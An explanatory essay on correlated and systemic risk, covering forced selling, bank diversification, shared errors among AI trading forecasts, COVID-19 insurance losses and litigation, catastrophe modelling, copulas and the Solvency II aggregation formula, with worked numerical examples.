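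Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds sold their positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages or other credit. Their sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and their purchases to close out bets against shares raised the prices of those that similar funds had also bet against. The other funds lost money on both sides and had to sell in turn. Khandani and Lo inferred this from prices because they did not have the funds' trading records. The quick recovery supports their explanation, since bad news about the companies would have lowered prices for longer.

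Forced selling can drive down the prices of even safe assets if enough investors borrow to hold them. In September 2022, British pension funds with leveraged positions in government bonds had to sell as bond prices fell, which pushed prices down further, until the Bank of England bought £19 billion of the bonds to stop the spiral.

Some popular remedies carry the same danger. Page and Panariello recommend "managed volatility", which means reducing risky holdings when volatility rises. This protects a single investor well, because high volatility tends to last and usually coincides with high correlations. But if many investors follow the rule, they will all sell when volatility rises, much like funds that have reached their borrowing limits. The evidence from past returns does not account for how widespread use of the rule would affect prices.

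### How similar diversification can raise joint failure

Even without forced selling, institutions that all diversify in the same way become more likely to fail together. Suppose two banks are each exposed to their own risk. The risks are independent and normally distributed, and a bank fails if its loss exceeds two standard deviations. Each bank then has a 2.3% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 0.023², or 0.05%.

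If the banks swap half of their exposures, both hold the same portfolio, the average of the two risks. Its standard deviation is 0.71 times the original, so a bank now fails only if the portfolio loses at least 2.83 of its standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.23%. If one bank fails, so does the other. Each bank is about a tenth as likely to fail as before, but joint failure is more than four times as likely.

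Before the swap, both banks failed only if each risk produced a loss above 2. Afterwards, both fail whenever the two losses add up to more than 4, so a loss of 4.5 on one risk can bankrupt both banks even if the other risk produces no loss. The chance of any failure falls sharply (last column of the table).

| Share of exposures swapped | A given bank fails | Both banks fail | At least one fails |
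|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28% | 0.05% | 4.50% |
| A quarter | 0.57% | 0.09% | 1.05% |
| Half | 0.23% | 0.23% | 0.23% |

Whether the full swap is worthwhile depends on how much worse a joint failure is than a single one. Two failures at once can cost more than twice as much as one, because no healthy bank remains to take over the failed banks' loans and customers. In this example, the full swap lowers the expected cost compared with no swap unless a joint failure is more than 24 times as costly as a single failure. A small amount of diversification gives each bank most of the safety of a full swap and adds little to the joint risk, so swapping a quarter is better than a full swap or no swap if a joint failure is between about 7 and 90 times as costly.

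Wolf Wagner argued in *Diversification at Financial Institutions and Systemic Crises* (2010) that diversification lowers each institution's chance of failure but makes a systemic crisis more likely. He also argued that institutions diversify too much because they do not bear the full cost of failing together. Nicholas Beale and colleagues extended the analysis to larger numbers of banks and assets in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). They found that when the cost to society rises faster than the number of failures, banks should still diversify, but each should hold a different mixture of assets.

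A regulator who examines banks one at a time would approve the full swap, since it makes each bank safer on its own. Capital rules that assign the same low risk to the same assets can even encourage it. Before 2008, the AAA tranches of mortgage pools made banks' portfolios more alike in the same way, because banks in many countries considered them a safe way to diversify.

Holding different mixtures of assets helps banks less if house prices affect every available asset, because two banks with no loans in common can still fail in the same year.

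### Traders who rely on similar AI systems

Investors can also become alike by using the same methods to decide what to buy. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, a preprint by Meng and Chen (2026), models a market in which some institutions rely on AI forecasts and others on human judgement. The errors in human forecasts are independent, but each AI forecast contains both an independent error and one shared by all the AI systems, for example because their developers used the same training data. The shared errors do not cancel out when the institutions trade, just as correlated insurance losses do not cancel out in a large pool.

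In this model, shared errors by themselves only make prices more volatile. Large losses grow disproportionately when prices also feed back into the forecasts, which happens if developers retrain the systems on prices that earlier forecasts have moved. Meng and Chen combine the proportion of institutions that use AI, the similarity of the systems and the strength of the feedback into one number r, and losses grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r). Forced selling leads to the same formula, with 9k in place of r.

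The simulation covers the equivalent of 20 years and contains 500 institutions, 1,000 traders who buy and sell at random, and a dealer who sets prices. The largest fall in the market was 13.8% when 10% of institutions used AI with a similarity of 0.3, and 39.8% when 90% used AI with a similarity of 0.7. If shared and individual errors vary equally, the correlation between two systems' errors is the square of the similarity, so it rises from 0.09 in the first case to 0.49 in the second.

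These results come from a simulated market, and the most severe case may be unrealistic even by the model's own standards. When Meng and Chen let the institutions choose for themselves, starting from 10%, adoption levelled off at about 41%. They describe normal volatility as similar in all cases, which would make the danger hard to notice in advance. But they also report volatility 48% above the baseline in the most severe case, so a regulator might have some warning.

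They estimate that AI adoption makes extreme losses in real markets 18% to 54% larger. To get this range, they infer the share of institutions using AI from how similar portfolios have become, and the strength of the feedback from how long prices stay away from estimates of fundamental value. They acknowledge that prices can also stay away from these estimates because investors learn slowly.

The most direct evidence comes from the holdings that large American investment managers report each quarter, which show that their portfolios have become slightly more alike. On a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical portfolios, the average for two managers rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2016–2022, and it reached 0.131 during the COVID-19 crisis in 2020. The growth of index funds and of a few very large technology companies could also have caused this rise. Meng and Chen try to allow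 for such influences but do not claim to have ruled them all out. Most of the data come from before institutions could use modern language models.

Quarterly holdings cannot show whether AI systems sell at the same moment in a crash. Meng and Chen cite the 12.4% one-day fall in Japan's Nikkei index in August 2024 as an example of how algorithms can amplify a small shock. But their figures for price movements within that day come from the model, and many observers blamed the fall on investors who had borrowed yen and had to repay quickly. Forced selling and similar algorithms would both make prices fall together, so separating their effects in an event like this requires records of who sold and why.

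Meng and Chen also tested possible remedies in their simulation. Requiring institutions to give some weight to human judgement lowered volatility by 26%. Slowing the fastest traders made matters worse, because AI traders withdrew and slower ones could not replace them. A limit of 0.5 on the similarity of AI systems helped only modestly. The simulation starts from a similarity of 0.6, so that limit lowers the correlation between two systems' errors only from 0.36 to 0.25, and a stricter limit might help more.

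## Pandemic losses across insurance lines

Insurers diversify across lines of business as well as places. A company that covers concerts, shops, exporters and hospitals does not normally expect all of them to claim in the same month. In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 and the lockdowns that followed produced claims from all four. The shares and bonds that insurers hold to pay claims lost value in the same weeks.

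### How one cause reached many lines

Some claims came directly from infections. Life insurers paid out on deaths, and workers' compensation insurers, which cover illness and injury at work, paid for hospital staff who caught the virus. Buchanan, Bozman and Twose (2021) estimate in *The COVID Year* that COVID claims from 2020 cost American workers' compensation insurers and self-insured employers $6.8 billion. Health-care workers accounted for about 65% of that cost. Severe cases made up 4% of the claims but 59% of the cost.

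Lockdowns caused most of the early losses outside life insurance. Event cancellation policies reimburse organisers who must cancel a concert or tournament. The reinsurer Swiss Re had $250 million at stake on the Tokyo Olympics alone, according to the trade magazine Carrier Management. Postponing the Games instead of cancelling them reduced the likely claim. Travellers claimed for abandoned trips. Shops, restaurants and hotels claimed on business interruption insurance, which replaces the income a firm loses while it cannot trade.

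The recession also threatened trade credit insurance, which pays suppliers whose customers fail to pay them, and directors' and officers' insurance, which covers managers whom shareholders sue. These losses came from contagion as well as a common factor. For example, if a closed restaurant could not pay its wine merchant, the merchant could claim on its trade credit policy.

Governments interrupted much of that contagion by keeping many firms solvent with loans and subsidies. In Europe, some governments also agreed to bear part of trade credit insurers' losses in return for premiums. By June 2021, Buchanan and colleagues saw few trade credit losses, though the premiums insurers paid to governments had raised their ratio of claims to premiums by about 30 percentage points. Mortgage insurers had also expected heavy losses, but American house prices rose and employment recovered.

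Lloyd's of London is a market where about 90 syndicates insure large and unusual risks. In *COVID-19 will see historic losses across the global insurance industry* (May 2020), it expected to pay its customers between $3 billion and $4.3 billion for pandemic losses. The table compares each line's share of that estimate with its share in a mid-2020 breakdown that Buchanan and colleagues reproduce.

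| Line of business at Lloyd's | May 2020 estimate | Mid-2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Event cancellation | 31% | 41% |
| Property | 29% | 25% |
| Credit | 11% | 10% |
| All others | 29% | 24% |

The last row of the May estimate combines 15 lines, so the pandemic had affected 18 in total. But event cancellation and property, where most claims were for business interruption, together accounted for 60% of the expected loss in May and 66% by mid-year. The number of lines affected is therefore a poor measure of accumulation. An insurer with claims in a dozen lines could have avoided serious losses if it sold little event cancellation or business interruption cover.

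### Forecasts and later tallies

Lloyd's also forecast that non-life insurers worldwide would have about $107 billion of underwriting losses in 2020, assuming that social distancing and lockdowns continued through the year. These losses would be similar to the claims from the hurricanes of 2005 or 2017. Lloyd's expected the value of insurers' investments to fall by a further $96 billion.

Other forecasts for property and casualty insurers ranged from $30 billion to over $100 billion in July 2020, with a consensus of about $50 billion to $70 billion, according to the reinsurance news service Artemis. But in November, the chairman of Lloyd's, Bruce Carnegie-Brown, thought $107 billion was too low. *Global COVID-19 Insurance Losses to Be Higher than Early Estimates* (Hussain, 2020) quotes him as expecting losses similar to those of 2017, when catastrophes cost insurers $144 billion.

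Companies later reported much smaller losses. Reinsurance News' *COVID-19 insurer & reinsurer loss reports* (2021) lists $37.4 billion of claims and reserves (money set aside for claims still to come) by June 2021. The insurance broker Howden counted about $44 billion of losses, including life insurance, by the end of September. That total made the pandemic the third-costliest catastrophe for insurers, after Hurricane Katrina and the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001.

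Howden's *Times are a-changin'* (2022) reports that companies announced more than $35 billion of losses in 2020, about 90% of them outside life insurance. Over the next nine months, they added $5.5 billion of life claims but only $1.2 billion of non-life claims. The non-life total was therefore roughly $33 billion to $35 billion, about a third of what Lloyd's had forecast.

These totals are not exact. Reinsurance News warns that an insurer and its reinsurer can both report the same loss, and that some companies on its list also trade at Lloyd's. But the totals omit insurers that published no figures. A large share of the total consisted of reserves, so the final cost could be higher or lower. These problems make the ratio of one third uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of about $70 billion.

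Policy limits explain part of the gap. In *COVID-19 Claims of $44B Are 3rd Largest Catastrophe Loss* (Cohn, 2022), Howden's head of analytics, David Flandro, says that insurers had sold a limited amount of event cancellation and similar cover, and that $40 billion nearly exhausted it. Once every policy has paid its limit, insurers pay nothing more for a longer lockdown, even though businesses keep losing money. Government support and court decisions in the United States also kept claims down.

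Lloyd's forecast for its own market is harder to judge because the May announcement did not specify whether the estimate was before or after reinsurance. Lloyd's reported in its annual results that COVID-19 cost it £3.4 billion (about $4.4 billion) in 2020 after recoveries from reinsurers, just above the top of the range it had given in May. Before those recoveries, it expected to pay customers £6.2 billion (about $7.9 billion), almost twice the top of the range. For the upper figure in its forecast, Lloyd's had assumed that restrictions would last only until the end of June.

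A forecast could also be too low. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, said in March 2020 that a one-in-200-year pandemic would cost its property and casualty reinsurance business about as much as a medium-sized natural catastrophe. By May 2021, it had reported $4.5 billion of COVID-19 losses and reserves, nearly as much as the whole Lloyd's market. That figure includes life and health claims, so it does not directly contradict the forecast, but it suggests that a low estimate for one division can be a poor guide to the whole company's risk.

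### Investments that fell and recovered

The expected $96 billion fall in investments would have nearly doubled the industry's loss, but Howden reports that asset values stopped growing only briefly and recovered quickly after governments and central banks intervened. Investors also supplied more than $26 billion of new capital to insurers and reinsurers in the 18 months after the first lockdowns. Lloyd's earned a return of 2.9% on its investments in 2020, down from 4.8% in 2019.

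Capital ratios recovered more slowly than share prices. The central solvency ratio at Lloyd's, which compares its central funds with the amount regulators require, fell from 238% at the end of 2019 to 205% on 19 March 2020, and had risen only to 209% by the end of 2020. It stayed well above the 100% minimum throughout.

Insurers were also fortunate in the timing. Share prices reached their low on 23 March 2020, before most of the claims arrived, so insurers had little reason to sell then. In a slump as long as that of 2008, they might have had to sell shares at low prices to pay for cancelled events and closed restaurants. The pandemic caused both the claims and the investment losses, but 2020 provides little evidence about how the two would combine if governments spent less.

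### How wording decided the size of the loss

A business interruption policy normally pays only if something such as a fire or flood has damaged the firm's property. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Supreme Court rules in favour of business interruption insurance payouts* (2021) explains that some British businesses had bought extensions to this cover. Some extensions applied if a disease occurred at or near the premises, and others applied if a public authority prevented access to the premises. Insurers refused to pay under many of these policies, so the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, brought a test case against eight of them.

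The courts considered 21 sample wordings. According to the law firm Gateley's *Business Interruption Insurance for losses arising out of the COVID-19 pandemic*, the FCA estimated that the outcome could affect 370,000 policyholders and another 700 types of policy sold by 60 insurers.

The main dispute was about causation. Suppose a café's policy covers losses that result from a notifiable disease within 25 miles. The insurers argued that the national lockdown would have closed the café even if nobody within 25 miles had been ill, so local cases did not cause the loss and the policy did not cover it. On this view, the policy would have paid for a closure that a council ordered after a local outbreak, but not for a national one.

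If the insurers had won, these policies would have covered isolated losses and excluded simultaneous ones. Claims from different cafés would have stayed nearly independent, and the owners would have borne the simultaneous losses themselves.

The Supreme Court rejected the argument in January 2021. It reasoned that ministers had responded to all the cases in the country together, so each case was an equally effective cause of the lockdown. The judges compared this to 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No one's push was necessary, but it would be absurd to say that none of them caused the fall. A café with this kind of policy therefore only had to show that someone within the radius had caught the disease before the government acted.

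The judges also overruled a 2010 decision about Hurricane Katrina. The storm had damaged Orient-Express Hotels' property in New Orleans, a hotel whose insurer successfully argued that guests would have stayed away from the devastated city even if the building had been intact. Two of the Supreme Court judges had taken part in the earlier case, one as an arbitrator and the other as the judge on appeal, and now concluded that they had been wrong. The FCA noted that business interruption policies had become more likely to cover storms and floods that damage a wide area. The ruling thus strengthened the dependence between claims after disasters unrelated to disease.

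British insurers had paid £1.5 billion on these policies by the time the FCA published a review of how they had handled the claims. American insurers won most of their court cases, even under policies with no virus exclusion, and many judges held that a virus does not physically damage property. Even a perfect model of the epidemic would not have predicted that a restaurant in London could have a valid claim when one in Chicago, closed on the same day for the same reason, had none.

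When many insurers copy the same policy wording, that wording becomes a common factor in their losses. A single court judgment in London changed the expected losses of dozens of companies, no matter how carefully each had spread its customers across towns and trades.

A second dispute was over how much of the loss reinsurers would bear. Reinsurance contracts often cover the part of an insurer's losses from one event that exceeds a threshold. Suppose an insurer pays 1,000 restaurants $50,000 each, or $50 million in total, and its reinsurer covers losses above $10 million from any one event. If the pandemic counts as one event, the insurer recovers $40 million. If two lockdowns count as separate events that cost $25 million each, it recovers $30 million. If every closure counts as a separate event, it recovers nothing.

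Some contracts instead define the trigger as a "catastrophe" or a "cause". Many cover only losses that occur within a set number of hours, a limit that is easier to apply to a storm than to a lockdown. Joy Langford, a lawyer, raised the same problem for a hospital facing many malpractice claims over its coronavirus precautions. Its insurer would want to treat the claims as a single loss so that the total passes the threshold.

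### Lines in which claims fell

Lockdowns also prevented accidents. Buchanan and colleagues cite American data showing that the number of general liability claims fell by 33% in 2020 and their cost by 23%. Claims against hotels, restaurants, schools and entertainment businesses roughly halved. These businesses were among the most likely to claim for interruption, so an insurer that sold them both liability and interruption cover had a partial hedge against lockdowns.

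People also drove less. Howden shows that losses in American motor liability, both private and commercial, fell by more than 5% in 2020. But the average claim became more expensive, partly because people drove differently and later because parts prices rose. Several motor insurers also returned some premiums to customers, which reduced the insurers' gain.

Part of the fall in liability claims was only a delay. With many courts closed, the median of the 50 largest American jury awards fell from over $100 million before the pandemic to about $20 million in 2020. Buchanan and colleagues also found that, in one large class of liability insurance, reported losses on accidents from 2012 to 2019 were 17% lower than expected from the usual development of claims. Lockdowns cannot have prevented accidents that had already happened, so some of these claims were probably late. Most insurers therefore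 kept their estimates of future claims at pre-pandemic levels.

Annuities provide another offset to life insurance claims. An annuity pays a customer an income for life, so the insurer saves money when annuitants die early. The net effect depends on which customers die. Suppose an insurer has 100,000 working-age customers with $200,000 of life cover each, and 100,000 retired customers who each receive $10,000 a year. A pandemic kills an extra 0.05% of the first group and 0.5% of the second. The insurer pays $10 million on 50 life policies. If the 500 annuitants would otherwise have lived for another eight years, it saves $40 million in annuity payments.

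In the first year, however, the saving is only $5 million, half of the life claims. A disease that mainly killed younger adults, as the 1918 influenza did to an unusual degree, would reverse the result. If the two death rates in the example were swapped, life claims would be $100 million and the total saving $4 million. Reinsurers and other companies that cover deaths but sell few annuities have little protection in either case.

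### Why geographic spread did not help

Hurricane Katrina and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had already shown that one disaster can affect many lines. The attacks led to claims for property, business interruption, aviation, workers' compensation and life insurance. Katrina cost insurers about $82 billion, according to *COVID-19 the third costliest catastrophe event for re/insurers, says Howden* (Gallin, 2022), which compares that loss with the pandemic's. Kousky and Cooke list Katrina's damage from wind, floods, toxic spills and fires that nobody could put out, along with claims in lines that earlier catastrophes had hardly affected, such as health and recreational boats.

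Both disasters were concentrated in a few places. An insurer with policies in New York, New Orleans, Tokyo and Madrid had most of its business outside whichever American city was hit. Reinsurers depend on this spread, and accept large losses in one region because premiums continue to arrive from the others.

The pandemic removed that protection because it triggered policies regardless of the country in which insurers had sold them. Philipp Cremer, a claims manager at the insurer Allianz, says in the company's *Covid-19 losses settle, but pandemic effects linger* that essentially every film, production and live-event policy in the world was triggered.

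Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 businesses around the world for $200,000 each, and once a century a pandemic closes them all. Its expected loss is $200 million a year, but when the pandemic comes it owes $20 billion, which is 100 years of premiums if it charges just enough to cover the expected loss.

Geographic diversification still helped in one respect, because judges in different countries interpreted policies differently. An insurer with customers in both Britain and the United States did better than one with the same policies only in Britain. Few insurers are likely to have planned for this, and relying on it would be unwise.

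The pandemic is clear evidence of accumulation, but nobody can estimate a tail-dependence coefficient from one event. Suppose two lines each have a century of records, and both had their worst year in 2020. At the one-in-100 level, the second line was extreme the only time the first was, so the observed frequency is 100%. But with one observation, the 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from 2.5% to 100%. Even that interval would be misleading, because people chose to study 2020 for its simultaneous losses across so many lines. Insurers have also rewritten their policies since then, so the links between lines will be different in the next pandemic.

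### Exclusions, bonds and public backstops

Insurers responded first by withdrawing cover. By the January 2021 contract renewals, they and their reinsurers had excluded communicable disease from many policies, as some have since done with AI. Howden expected these exclusions to keep property and event cancellation losses much lower if the Omicron variant led to new shutdowns. An exclusion reduces dependence between an insurer's lines by leaving the loss with its customers, who usually have much less capital and cannot diversify.

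The World Bank had already tried passing pandemic risk to investors. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds whose holders would lose money if an outbreak met certain conditions, and it arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps. A coronavirus outbreak had to be at least 12 weeks old and have killed at least 250 people, including more than 20 in a second country. The Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed over 2,000 people without triggering a payment, because it caused too few deaths in other countries. COVID-19 met the conditions in spring 2020, and 64 poor countries received about $196 million. The World Bank did not issue a second set of bonds.

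In *Supporting global recovery and resilience for customers and economies* (2020), Lloyd's proposed returning to the capital markets on a larger scale. It put the capital of commercial insurers and reinsurers at about $2 trillion, compared with $180 trillion under management in the capital markets. But pandemic bonds lack the independence from share prices that helps to sell other catastrophe bonds. In 2020, holders of the World Bank's pandemic bonds faced losses within weeks of the crash in American shares, so they would probably want a higher return to take the same risk again.

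Lloyd's accepted that protection on a national scale would also need government support. Under its plan for a reinsurer, "Black Swan Re", insurers would pool funds to pay the first losses from a pandemic or another systemic disaster, and a government guarantee would cover the rest. A second scheme, "Recover Re", would give businesses money immediately and collect payment over many years. Lloyd's argued that emergency aid makes taxpayers pay and gives businesses no incentive to reduce their risk beforehand. It also had a commercial interest, since its members would earn premiums from the new cover.

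Reinsurers excluded terrorism after the 2001 attacks, and in 2002 the US Congress agreed to share insurers' future losses from terrorism. A similar bill for pandemics, introduced in May 2020 with an annual limit of $750 billion, did not pass. A government can spread such losses over time more easily than insurers can. But it decides when to close businesses, so a guarantee would add to the cost of its lockdown orders and might make it slower to issue them.

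Carnegie-Brown complained in November 2020 that governments were too focused on the short term to take up the Lloyd's plan. Some did create narrower schemes. Britain set aside £500 million to compensate film and television producers for coronavirus delays that insurers would no longer cover.

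## How catastrophe modellers and reinsurers combine perils

Insurers have observed only one worldwide shutdown, during the pandemic, and their records of hurricanes and earthquakes are often just as sparse. Many stretches of coast have no severe hurricane in their claims history. Catastrophe modellers therefore simulate thousands of years of disasters and calculate what each one would cost. If a simulated hurricane damages houses by both wind and water, the two losses fall in the same year, so modellers don't have to estimate how strongly they depend on each other.

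Insurers adopted these models after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992. Andrew bankrupted eleven insurers, all of which had concentrated their business too heavily, according to *Modeling Dependence in Catastrophe Risk Portfolio and Optimizing Capital Loading* (Zhao, 2010), a master's thesis written at the reinsurer PartnerRe.

### From a simulated storm to a table of years

A catastrophe model calculates losses in four steps.

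1. Hazard. The modeller compiles a catalogue of possible events and gives each an annual frequency. One storm in the catalogue that Zhao used occurs on average once in about 3,500 years. For each event, the model calculates the wind speed or depth of water at every insured address.
2. Exposure. The insurer supplies the location, value, age, height and use of each building.
3. Vulnerability. A damage curve converts the wind speed or water depth into a share of the building's value.
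4. Policy terms. The model subtracts deductibles and applies limits to find what the insurer owes.

Suppose a hurricane brings winds of 200 km/h and a metre of water to a house worth $300,000. The damage curves put the wind damage at 30% of the house's value, or $90,000, and the water damage at 40%, or $120,000. The owner has separate wind and flood policies, each with a deductible of $10,000 and a limit of $100,000. The wind policy pays $80,000 and the flood policy pays its limit of $100,000.

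The model repeats this for every insured building and every event in the catalogue. To build a year loss table, it draws the number of events in each simulated year, picks that many from the catalogue according to their frequencies, and adds up the losses. The table below shows five years of losses for a small insurer, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Events | Wind loss | Flood loss | Year's total | Largest event |
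|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | River flood | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | Hurricane | 90 | 60 | 150 | 150 |
| 4 | Windstorm | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | Windstorm, river flood | 30 | 25 | 55 | 30 |

The worst wind and flood losses both come in year 3 because one hurricane caused both. The table includes this dependence without anyone choosing a correlation or a copula. An analyst who treated the wind and flood columns as independent would pair each of the five wind losses with each of the five flood losses. Only one of these 25 pairs adds up to 150, so the chance of a loss that large would appear to be 4% instead of 20%.

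*NatPar* (Assa, 2026) describes the two curves that modellers usually draw from such a table. One gives the chance that the year's total losses exceed each amount, and the other gives the chance that losses from the year's largest event do. In the example, total losses exceed 50 in two years out of five, but the largest event's losses do so in only one. An insurer needs the first curve to set its capital and the second to decide how much reinsurance to buy against a single disaster.

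In a table of 10,000 simulated years, losses exceed the 0.5% Value-at-Risk in 50, which is enough to estimate that threshold fairly precisely for the simulated world, but the real world may differ. If a damage curve is 20% too low, the model underestimates the losses from every simulated storm. Simulating more years does not correct the error, and insurers that license the same model share it. Customers cannot always check the curves, because some companies that sell catastrophe models keep their methods secret.

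### Storm clusters, climate and repair costs

The simplest models draw the number of events from a Poisson distribution, which assumes that storms arrive independently at a constant average rate. But real storms often come in groups. Windstorms Lothar and Martin crossed France within about two days of each other in December 1999, and four hurricanes struck Florida in 2004.

One cause is that conditions over the ocean stay favourable for storms for a whole season or longer. Zhao cites an average of 7.7 Atlantic hurricanes a year in the period up to 2005, compared with five a year over the previous 25 years. A modeller can represent this by letting the average rate vary. In the table below, both columns have a long-run average of one damaging storm a year, but in the last column the average is 0.5 in half of all years and 1.5 in the other half.

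| Storms in a year | Constant rate | Varying rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 41.5% |
| Three or more | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Five or more | 0.37% | 0.94% |

With clustering, a year with five storms occurs once in 107 years instead of once in 273. Quiet years also become more common, so the average does not change. The largest single event hardly changes either, because clustering adds storms to some years without making any of them stronger. An insurer that looked only at its largest-event curve would miss the effect.

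The same approach can connect different perils. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes and bring heavy rain to California. A modeller can assign each simulated year a climate state that sets the frequency of every peril. Losses from Atlantic hurricanes and Californian floods would then partly offset each other, while Australian fires and Californian floods, the pair that Kousky and Cooke mention, would tend to coincide. This takes more work than choosing a correlation between annual losses, but the modeller can check each link against weather records, which are much longer than claims records, and can change it if the climate changes.

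Demand surge, the rise in repair costs after a disaster, depends on the size of the whole event, so the model has to add it after calculating the damage to individual buildings. Suppose repairs cost 20% more after any event that causes more than $100 million of claims. In the five-year table, only the hurricane passes that threshold, and its cost rises from $150 million to $180 million. In practice the threshold should depend on the damage to all buildings in the area, including those that other companies insure.

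### Where copulas enter

When the same simulated event produces two losses, the model already contains their dependence. Modellers use copulas where no simulated event connects the losses, or where they lack the physical knowledge to simulate one.

One such place is the hazard itself. A model of winter damage in Britain has to specify how cold Leeds is when London freezes. Koumoutsaris (2017), in *A catastrophe model for insurance losses due to freeze events*, divided the United Kingdom into 170 squares and measured the severity of frost in each over 51 winters, by adding up the temperatures on consecutive days below freezing and taking the largest total of each winter. Koumoutsaris then fitted an extreme-value distribution to each square and linked the squares with a vine copula.

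A vine copula builds a joint distribution out of two-variable copulas. For three squares, it might link square 1 with square 2, square 2 with square 3, and then squares 1 and 3 for a given severity of frost in square 2. Each link can have its own copula family and tail dependence. A vine for 170 squares has 14,365 links. Koumoutsaris simulated 10,000 winters from the fitted vine. From these, he estimated that the winter of 1962–63, one of the coldest on record, was about a one-in-80-year event, and that the industry's one-in-200-year loss from burst pipes was £1.1 billion.

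A goodness-of-fit test found no significant mismatch between the vine and the data, but this is limited reassurance because 51 winters provide very little evidence about which of 14,365 pairs freeze hardest together. Vine users also usually make the simplifying assumption that each conditional copula stays the same whatever the value of the variable it is conditioned on, as Dias, Ismail and Zhang (2025) explain in *Copula-Based Risk Aggregation and the Significance of Reinsurance*. In the freeze model, the link between Leeds and London, given the frost in Birmingham, would have to be the same whether Birmingham's winter was mild or severe.

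Copulas are also useful when a company buys its windstorm model from one supplier and its flood model from another. Each supplier delivers a table of 10,000 simulated years, but year 1 in the wind table is unrelated to year 1 in the flood table. Adding the tables row by row therefore treats wind and flood as independent, which the analyst may not have intended. The analyst can use a copula to reorder the rows so that bad wind years tend to coincide with bad flood years.

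The third use is for lines of business such as liability and motor insurance, for which insurers have claims data but often no catalogue of events.

### Joining lines of business one pair at a time

A Gaussian copula for a company with five lines of business needs ten correlations and still assumes that no pair of lines has tail dependence. Philipp Arbenz, Christoph Hummel and Georg Mainik studied a simpler procedure in 2012. The analyst joins two lines with a copula, treats their combined loss as a new line, joins that to another, and continues until one total remains. Five lines need only four copulas, and each can belong to a different family.

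The method reorders simulated losses, a technique that goes back to Ronald Iman and William Conover in 1982. Suppose an analyst simulates five years of losses for commercial fire and household insurance independently, then draws five pairs from a copula and notes only their ranks, with 5 for the largest. For each year, the analyst then matches the fire loss and the household loss that have the ranks in that year's pair.

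| Year | Fire + household, as first drawn | Ranks from the copula | Fire + household, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 + 30 = 42 | 5 and 5 | 50 + 60 = 110 |
| 2 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 4 and 2 | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| 3 | 50 + 15 = 65 | 3 and 4 | 12 + 30 = 42 |
| 4 | 7 + 60 = 67 | 2 and 1 | 7 + 8 = 15 |
| 5 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 1 and 3 | 3 + 15 = 18 |

Each line still has the same five losses, so its marginal distribution is unchanged, and the average total is still 43. But the total for the worst year has risen from 67 to 110 because the two largest losses now fall in the same year. The analyst can then sort the five new totals and combine them with the motor insurance losses in the same way.

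The procedure needs one more assumption to determine the full joint distribution. Given the combined fire and household loss, motor losses must be independent of how that loss is split between the two lines. A hailstorm would violate this assumption, because if most of a large combined loss comes from damaged roofs, many cars are probably dented too, whereas if it comes from one factory fire, motor claims are probably normal. The distribution of the company's total loss does not depend on the assumption, since the copula at each step determines the distribution of the next total. The assumption matters when a company wants to know how much each line contributes to a bad year, for example to decide which lines should bear the cost of capital.

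Dias and colleagues applied the method to five lines that made up more than 85% of the Australian general insurance market. They measured each line's quarterly claims as a share of its premiums, and at each step they joined the pair with the highest Kendall's tau. They paired household insurance with commercial fire insurance, and liability insurance with compulsory insurance for road accident injuries. They then added ordinary motor insurance to the household and fire pair, and linked the two groups with a final copula.

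For claims before reinsurance, a mixture of copulas with tail dependence at both ends fitted best at the three lower steps. At the top step, which combines the property and motor group with the injury and liability group, a Gaussian copula fitted best, and the estimated tail dependence was zero. But Dias and colleagues had only 26 quarters of data, and the worst 10% of those is fewer than three quarters, so the true tail dependence could still be substantial. The top step also determines how much capital the whole company saves by diversifying.

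They also found that reinsurance clearly reduced the risk of commercial fire insurance, ordinary motor insurance and all lines combined, but not of the other three lines, where the confidence intervals before and after reinsurance overlapped. The simulation covered only 1,000 quarters, so the estimates for the worst 1% were based on just ten. A longer simulation would easily fix that, but there would still be only 26 quarters of real data.

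### The Solvency II formula

Many European insurers do not simulate the joint distribution of all their losses. They use the standard formula in the Solvency II rules, which first sets a capital requirement for each type of risk and then combines the requirements:

Total = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼCᵢCⱼ)

Here Cᵢ is the requirement for risk i, and rᵢⱼ is a coefficient that the law prescribes for each pair, equal to 1 when i and j are the same. If two risks each require 100 and their coefficient is 0.25, the total is

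√(100² + 100² + 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 100) = √25,000 = 158

Adding the two requirements would give 200, so the insurer gets a credit of 42 for diversification. With a coefficient of zero, the total would be 141.

Annex IV of the Solvency II Directive sets the correlation coefficient between market risk and non-life insurance risk at 0.25, and between life and non-life insurance risk at zero. A coefficient of zero leaves out events like the COVID-19 pandemic, which affected both. The detailed regulation also uses zero between natural perils, so it combines windstorm, flood, earthquake, hail and subsidence as if they were unrelated. These rules are in force in 2026, and a revised directive, published in January 2025, applies from 30 January 2027.

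The formula is exact for jointly normal losses, because capital above the expected loss is then a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, and the formula is the rule for the standard deviation of a sum, scaled by that multiple. It can be badly wrong for other distributions. In the simplified hurricane model from the beginning, wind and flood damage had a rank correlation of only 0.03, but every one-in-200 wind year was also a one-in-200 flood year. If each peril requires capital of 100, the two together require 200. The formula gives 141 with a correlation coefficient of zero and only slightly more with 0.03. European storms can also cause both kinds of damage, as Xynthia did when it brought high winds and coastal flooding to western France in 2010.

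The coefficient that produces the right total therefore differs from the correlation measured in ordinary years. An insurer with a reliable simulation can calculate it from the simulated total. If two perils require capital of 100 each and the simulated total is 180, the coefficient must be (180² − 100² − 100²) / (2 × 100 × 100), or 0.62. Regulators can also allow for tail dependence by setting coefficients above the measured correlations. A single coefficient cannot suit every insurer, though, because a combined storm and flood is a greater risk to one that covers houses on the coast than to one whose customers live on hills.

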